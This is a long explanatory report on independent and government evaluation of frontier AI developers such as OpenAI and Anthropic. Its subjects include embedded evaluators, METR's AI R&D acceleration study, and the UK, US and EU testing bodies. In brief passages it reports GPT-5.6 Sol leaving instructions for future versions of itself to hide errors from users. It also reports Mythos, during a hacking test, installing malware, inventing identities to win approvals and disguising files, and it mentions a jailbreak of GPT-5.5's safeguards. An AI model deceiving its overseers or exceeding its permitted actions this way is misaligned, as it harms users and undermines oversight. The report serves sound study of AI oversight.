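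Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. There is reason to doubt at least the first. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

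METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.

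Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI debug and monitor training runs. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The agreement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three do.

The table compares OpenAI's terms with the terms at Anthropic for the embedded team and, separately, for an earlier METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

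| | Anthropic: METR's research study | Anthropic: METR's embedded team | OpenAI: four outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether AI is speeding up the company's research | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions about alignment and safeguards |
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Announced on 15 October 2026 | Announced on 16 November 2026; four months for Apollo |
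| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | Some of the researchers' resources, but no internal messaging |
| Pay | None, but free use of models | METR takes none | METR takes none |
| Publication | A public version, after Anthropic's redactions | Without prior approval | Two reports from Apollo; some findings from Goodfire |
| Redaction | Anything not already public | Limited categories, such as customer data | For Apollo, confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

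### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

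Even in an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

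This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, since a single engineer can be wrong. But asking for confirmation also reveals to the company what somebody said. If only a few approved people could have known it, managers may be able to guess who said it. That is a real deterrent at a company that had recently fired two employees, both of whom linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

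OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could speak only to colleagues on a list and could not read the company's messages would not have normal access. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI mentioned the Accord in its announcement but not Altman's pledge, which he suspects the company is retreating from. The Accord is much easier to satisfy, since it requires only an independent auditor or evaluator of some kind.

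Still, OpenAI chose capable groups and gave them important questions. Mowshowitz thinks it deserves credit because nobody forced it to act, while ITPro says political pressure did. Both are partly right, because no law required the agreements, but OpenAI had good reason to show that it was taking safety seriously after the summer's incidents. A company in that position can also reduce access once the pressure eases.

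### METR's study of Anthropic's research

The study of Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of what deep access can produce. It concerns a risk that outsiders can hardly measure. If AI models do more of the building of better AI models, progress may speed up, leaving the company less time to find and fix each new danger. In the extreme case, often called recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI builds the next with little human help.

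METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks.

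The researchers started with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each of its models. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. They also examined Anthropic's records of computing power, training efficiency, staff numbers and code, and interviewed about 15 people. Two Anthropic specialists in this kind of measurement helped them throughout.

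The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

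METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the 80% figure very uncertain, and that staff described AI mostly as an assistant rather than a replacement.

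METR also gave very little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal Slack polls in which some Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR discounted these estimates because people had put little effort into them, and because one engineer's faster coding does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The index is biased toward tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR found no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in this finding.

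### What the private report said

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

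The difference between "less than 2" and "about 2" matters because, under version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the duties of outside review and delay depend partly on whether a model could fit two years of progress into one. The policy measures progress against the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR uses a later period, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A company deciding whether it has reached 2 therefore has a reason to prefer an estimate just under 2.

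METR reviewed that part of the Risk Report separately. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

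Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' study. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her comment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. An outside evaluator can therefore now dispute Anthropic's reading of its policy with knowledge of the private evidence, but Anthropic still decides how the policy applies.

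Anthropic's public statement agreed with its central estimate, and a short summary always leaves out some of the doubt, so this does not prove that Anthropic misled anyone. But without an outsider who had read both versions, the public could not have known that the doubt existed.

### What readers can still check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. The full report ran to about 100 pages. As protection, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

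McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

This argument is serious because a description of Anthropic's most effective training methods would be useful to every competitor, including careless ones. McCandlish also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive, so the redactions protected the company's profits as well as the public. Readers cannot tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety.

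Outsiders can check part of the main estimate. Test results for released models are public, so anyone can build a similar index. But the case for acceleration is much weaker without the models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. If Anthropic releases the remaining models, outsiders can test them and check whether the scores match those METR reported.

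The causes are harder to check. Readers have to take METR's word that AI, not computing power, explains most of the acceleration and that no bottleneck is in sight. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes a serious misunderstanding of the data less likely. But his agreement isn't independent confirmation, since Anthropic supplied the data.

Someone with legal power could do more. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should read METR's full report. A less confrontational option is to let a second evaluator read the full evidence in confidence and publish only whether it agrees with the first. Like the re-checks in Gujarat, this would test the first group's work, and it would do so without revealing more secrets to the public. Readers would no longer depend on one group's judgement.

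The embedded team's reports should, in principle, be easier to check. McCandlish said the November study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. Records of staff numbers or training efficiency do not clearly fall within the categories that Anthropic reserved in October. If the embedded team's first major report has as many gaps as the November study, the new terms will have changed less than Anthropic suggested.

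### How much confidence each arrangement supports

In a January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues proposed four increasingly demanding AI Assurance Levels, which are useful for comparing these arrangements. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, auditors check the company continuously, with methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them.

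The traditional pre-release test of a model belongs near the bottom, as does METR's October review of the misalignment section, which relied on a single document written by the company. Reviewers working from such a document can find weak arguments or missing evidence, but they would probably not notice if it left out an incident.

The November study supports more confidence because METR saw many kinds of evidence and could compare them. To hide a change in pace, a company would have had to make its test scores, staffing data, computing records and interviews all misleading in the same way. But Anthropic collected much of the data, withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews, so METR would have found a mistake more easily than a deliberate deception.

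Apollo's work at OpenAI is similar but narrower in scope. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, unsafe or harmful to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable. That clause is sensible, but Apollo could enforce it only if it learned that the data existed and why OpenAI had withheld them. Access to the systems that hold the data would be a better protection than OpenAI's promise about its reasons for withholding them.

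Anthropic's embedded team has the best chance of moving up the scale, because its members can search internal systems themselves instead of relying on what the company chooses to show them. They could draw a random sample of incidents and compare it with what the company reported, much as the Hugging Face investigators did with the agents' messages. Even so, six people working mostly on the company's own equipment would struggle to catch a determined effort to deceive them, and none of these arrangements comes close to the highest level.

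A favourable report should carry less weight than an unfavourable one. If METR says that Anthropic has understated a risk, it is contradicting the company that gave it access, and it presumably has evidence. If METR says it found no problem, there may be none, or METR may not have had access to the records or people that would have revealed one.

### The evaluators' own conflicts

METR says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations or risk assessments, and KSL reports that donations fund the organisation. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, because METR loses no fee when it gives a failing verdict, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could lose theirs under the old system.

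METR accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. During the November study, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. METR also uses tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for its own research and engineering. The companies are then in effect covering part of METR's general costs, because it would otherwise have to buy the tokens or do less research. METR could reduce this conflict fairly cheaply by publishing the value of the tokens from each company and paying for any it uses for its own work.

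Access is the harder problem. METR lists 15 reports on the models it has evaluated since 2023. It produced 12 in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, written without any company's involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. Because METR's main work depends on two companies, it has a lot to lose by offending either, and it has admitted that this concern affected some of its drafting in the Hugging Face report.

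Some evidence suggests that METR criticises the companies anyway. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions too crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published both the original and updated versions of its review and told readers to rely on the original. Anthropic nonetheless admitted METR as its first embedded team five months later.

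People move between these organisations too. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write its October review of Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who has since been a trustee at Anthropic and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These connections bring expertise that is hard to find elsewhere, but they may also make it awkward to accuse a former colleague of carelessness. An evaluator who hopes to work at a frontier developer also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

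Shares create a more direct conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is good evidence of independence, but a company that might later be for sale has to think about how a possible buyer sees it. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, so a competitor of OpenAI has a small financial interest in one of OpenAI's assessors. Goodfire may handle this well, but readers of its findings about OpenAI should know about the investment.

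Donations can bring the same conflict back in a less visible form. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and some of its shareholders care a great deal about AI safety. If they give generously to evaluators, part of the evaluators' income may depend on the value of a company they assess, even though the company pays them nothing. An evaluator can limit this by publishing its donors' names and refusing large gifts from people with a major stake in a developer.

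Evaluators may also be biased toward finding danger. People usually join an AI safety group because they are already worried about AI, and donors may give more after an alarming report. This bias probably does not explain the November result, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the public can't rule it out without seeing the evidence, which is another reason for a second evaluator to check that evidence.

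### Six people for a very large job

The November study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of work for one person. That is not much for a question as difficult as whether AI is starting to speed up its own development. METR recommends two further kinds of assessment for every leading developer. One covers the company's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour. The other covers whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

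METR's agreements with OpenAI cover parts of those two topics, while its embedded team at Anthropic could in principle examine all three. But six people cannot do this in much depth. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work in November alone, and the evaluators have to understand what both those employees and the models are doing.

Working for both companies lets METR compare their methods and notice when one has solved a problem that the other still has. But each company has to worry that its secrets will reach the other, which gives it a reason to restrict what METR sees. Separate teams would reduce that worry, though METR would then need even more staff.

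Extending the arrangement to all six signatories of the White House Accord, with six evaluators at each, would take 36 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, an invented but not extravagant figure for this field, the total would be $18 million a year. That is a small expense for frontier developers, but a nonprofit would have to raise it from donors every year. A common pool like the one in the Gujarat experiment could pay for the work, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to let in evaluators that someone else chose.

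## Government testers in Britain and the United States, and the EU's regulator

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Britain and the United States have passed no law giving their AI testers access to companies' models, so these testers, like nonprofits, rely on the companies' consent. The European Union's regulator, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to demand information, order a developer to reduce a model's risks and impose fines.

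Three public bodies carry out most government checks on AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous abilities, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan. AISI has almost six times as much funding, which works out to nearly $90 million, and more than three times the staff.

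| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no law of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, with no law of its own | The AI Act |
| Budget and staff | Nearly $90 million a year; over three times CAISI's staff | About $15 million in 2026 | Paid from the Commission's budget; more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
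| Can it test before release? | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | It can demand access to a model, but does not routinely test before release |
| Can it publish? | Yes, but it has published few detailed results for named models | Not since June 2026, when the White House stopped it | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
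| Can it impose a fine? | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How Britain gets access

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government announced it under its original name in November 2023, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and asked it to test new models before and after release for dangers ranging from bias to a complete loss of human control. It does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Companies give it early access under voluntary agreements, and its researchers remove many of the restrictions that public users would face. They then report their findings to the developer so it can fix problems before release.

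Companies benefit from the arrangement too, which is probably why it lasted. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, all list several weaknesses that AISI found. A company that fixes such a weakness early avoids some embarrassment and can also tell customers that a respected government body has tested its product.

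But the companies are American, so their own government can interfere with the bargain. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished reviewing them. AISI had no legal right to object. AISI regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and in October AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

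Access was uneven before the White House's request became known. A government spokesperson said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AISI wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan acknowledged in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on another's technology cannot assume any such arrangement will last.

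A British law could require any company that sells a model in Britain to let AISI test it first. The law would give a company a reason to resist pressure from Washington, but the company could also respond by not selling its newest model in Britain. That threat would be more believable in Britain than in the EU because Britain's market is much smaller.

### What a British test found

In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos model a hacking exercise. According to Eastern Eye, the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. It also researched its targets and adjusted its approach to them. Nobody had told it to do any of this. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, and AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

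Anthropic presumably had good reason to look for such behaviour, and its own tests may have missed it because they used different problems. That is a good reason to have a second tester even when the first one is honest. The public also learned of the behaviour from a body that doesn't sell AI models.

The exercise appears to be the same one that went wrong for AISI. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave the agents in one test internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most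 of its testing at the end of September.

AISI is less open about its ordinary results. By January 2026 it had published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had also published combined results from 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, about one in 29, succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. But AISI did not say which results belonged to which model, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model, and the developer with the worst results did not suffer for them.

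AISI probably keeps models anonymous partly because developers give it access voluntarily. A company that expected AISI to rank it last could decline to take part. AISI could name models more freely if developers had to submit to its tests.

### America's testing centre

CAISI began under President Biden in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation, though Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its main work stayed much the same. It still tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) calls it by another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

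OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024. In May 2026, CAISI renegotiated those agreements and added ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings.

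METR and Apollo cannot easily offer classified testing, because a tester may need information that the government will not share with a nonprofit to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is right. But this focus on national security leaves out most other harms. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wants public testers to also examine threats to privacy and to reliable information.

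Hatheway also argues that CAISI is not independent of the companies. It tests only with their consent, and it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. An agency with that job has to keep companies willing to cooperate, even when its findings are unwelcome. She prefers a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. This would remove the financial dependence, but the institutes would still need someone to make the companies hand over their models.

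OpenAI's behaviour fits her argument but does not prove it. When the centre's future was in doubt in June 2026, OpenAI talked to officials about the importance of preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A company might defend a tester because the tester is lenient, or because it prefers scientists it knows to intelligence officials who could delay its products without explaining why.

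### Political control of CAISI

The clearest threat to CAISI's independence in 2026 came from the White House. In April, officials removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. To take the job, he had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country. In May, the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the announcement within a week. Reuters received no explanation from the department or the White House (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

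In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order that gave security officials more influence over testing. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the third chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. PBS News added that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

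Publishing findings makes political interference visible. If CAISI publishes a finding that a model is dangerous and the government then approves the model, people can ask why, which they wouldn't know to do if the finding stayed private. Some findings need to stay secret, particularly those that would help an attacker, but CAISI had published assessments for months without having to reveal everything it knew.

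The government has also kept its testing rules secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests in August, soon after AI agents had broken into several companies. A month later it had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the government declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a company's conduct with this framework in the way that the Midas Project compared OpenAI's conduct with OpenAI's own framework.

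### Who decided on GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI had found that it was the best model in the world at individual hacking tasks and could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected customers, but OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to ordinary users and relied on safeguards to refuse their dangerous hacking requests. The safeguards allowed some of these requests from people OpenAI had vetted.

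AISI also tested those safeguards, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly check the final version before the release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

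So OpenAI alone decided that the fix was good enough. It may well have been right, and Transformer acknowledges that OpenAI also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts. But although the testing had found a serious fault, it was voluntary, and neither AISI nor CAISI could have made the company wait a few days for a second test to check the repair. A short delay would have done little harm compared with a model whose safeguards a skilled attacker could defeat in an afternoon.

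Two months later, in June, the US government showed that it could intervene when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the order to Anthropic as the outcome of a struggle between senior officials, business leaders and a former adviser with influence over the president. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect.

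OpenAI decided in April and politicians decided in June, and neither had to follow the testers' advice. The June decisions probably protected the public better from a careless company, because someone other than the developer could say no. But a company could not know in advance what test it had to pass, and an official could have favoured a friendly company or punished a hostile one without having to explain why.

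### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission already has legal powers that CAISI lacks. It can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and it can sue them over unfair or deceptive practices. At the end of September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

An investigation of this kind can uncover evidence that a company would not volunteer, such as emails in which managers discussed a known risk. Such evidence would help hold companies to their promises in the White House Accord, which carry no penalty of their own. However, the Commission does not test models before release, and it can more easily punish a company that misled people about a model's safety than one that honestly described a dangerous model.

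It also faces a political conflict. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Ferguson may do both jobs fairly, but suing a leading American developer could conflict with the force's aim of keeping America ahead in AI.

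### What the EU requires

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Any company that offers one in the EU must keep technical documents about it, explain its abilities and limits to firms that build it into their products, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", the danger of large-scale harm across society. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking. These duties apply even if anyone can download the model, according to Arab48's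 *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

These duties took effect in August 2025, though companies have longer to comply for models they released before then. The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can follow it to show that it obeys the Act, but one that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

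### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting. More than a thousand people and organisations took part, including AI companies, universities, copyright holders and civil society groups. They commented on three drafts before the Commission published the final text in July 2025. The developers of large models also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that these workshops gave the developers privileged access.

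This process was much more open than the writing of a company's own safety framework. It resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, but only at the drafting stage. The groups that commented on the Code have no right to see what a developer later sends to the AI Office, or to prosecute a developer that breaks its promises.

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires each developer to write its own safety framework and set its own levels of acceptable risk, so the EU still relies partly on company-written rules. But the Code specifies much more of what a framework must contain than California's SB 53 does, and the AI Office can challenge a framework it thinks inadequate.

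The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that all of this is done properly. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement partly answers Braithwaite's worry that managers would weaken a compliance group by denying it resources, though outsiders may find it hard to judge how much is enough.

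### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

The Code's safety chapter requires developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

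The first exception avoids pointless work on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison with an older model, and its choice of that model could matter a great deal. Google's update of Deep Think, for example, scored far above Gemini 3 Pro on one reasoning test. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators can test frontier models. But companies could come to use it routinely, because one that offers poor access or too little time may find no suitable evaluator willing to do the work.

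The developer still appoints the evaluator. A random draw like Gujarat's would be hard to organise with so few candidates, but the AI Office could keep a list of qualified evaluators and choose from it when a developer says it cannot find one.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and other information. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model and run its own evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

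The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the regulator caught every breach, a 3% fine would cancel the $0.8 billion gain from releasing a model too soon in the earlier example if the company's turnover were about $27 billion. If the regulator caught half of all breaches, the turnover would have to be about $53 billion.

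The fine may still be too small to deter a fast-growing company that has little revenue now but expects much more. The power to remove a model from the market does not have this weakness, because the company's loss grows with the value of its European business. But the Commission may be reluctant to use that power, because removing a model would also hurt European firms that had built products on it.

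### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they came shortly after several well-publicised security incidents at leading AI developers, including the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had reported to the EU under the AI Act.

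Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent the second set to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

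Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information", and a company can face a fine for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. This is a large advantage over the voluntary reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AI Office asks whether a developer used outside evaluators and the developer leaves out an evaluation that went badly, the omission is an offence.

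By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Chinese companies were among those it had questioned. It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By early December, no fine or order to withdraw a model had been reported. A request for information is usually an early step in an investigation, so four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office is timid.

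### Do governments have the skill?

AISI is strong evidence that officials can understand the technology well enough to oversee it, despite a common objection that they cannot. It found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours, and several other governments and independent evaluators now use its testing software, Inspect. It recruited good technical staff despite paying less than the companies. CAISI also has some of the best technical people in Washington, according to Transformer, despite its small budget and frequent changes of leader.

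The objection is stronger against the EU. In May 2026 the Commission could not test the most advanced American models itself. OpenAI had offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. AISI had already tested Mythos without any legal power to demand access. The Commission has since started building its own secure test environments and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, but it has yet to show that it can find problems that a developer has missed.

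AISI's own incident shows that skilled people can also lose control of a test. The same thing happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it reflects the difficulty of the work more than a weakness specific to government. Still, any law giving more agencies access to unrestricted models should require them to meet security standards too.

Even good testers cannot settle every question. In November, AISI told Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If a regulator had to certify such a system as safe, it would be guessing, just as the company would be.

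### Can governments stay independent?

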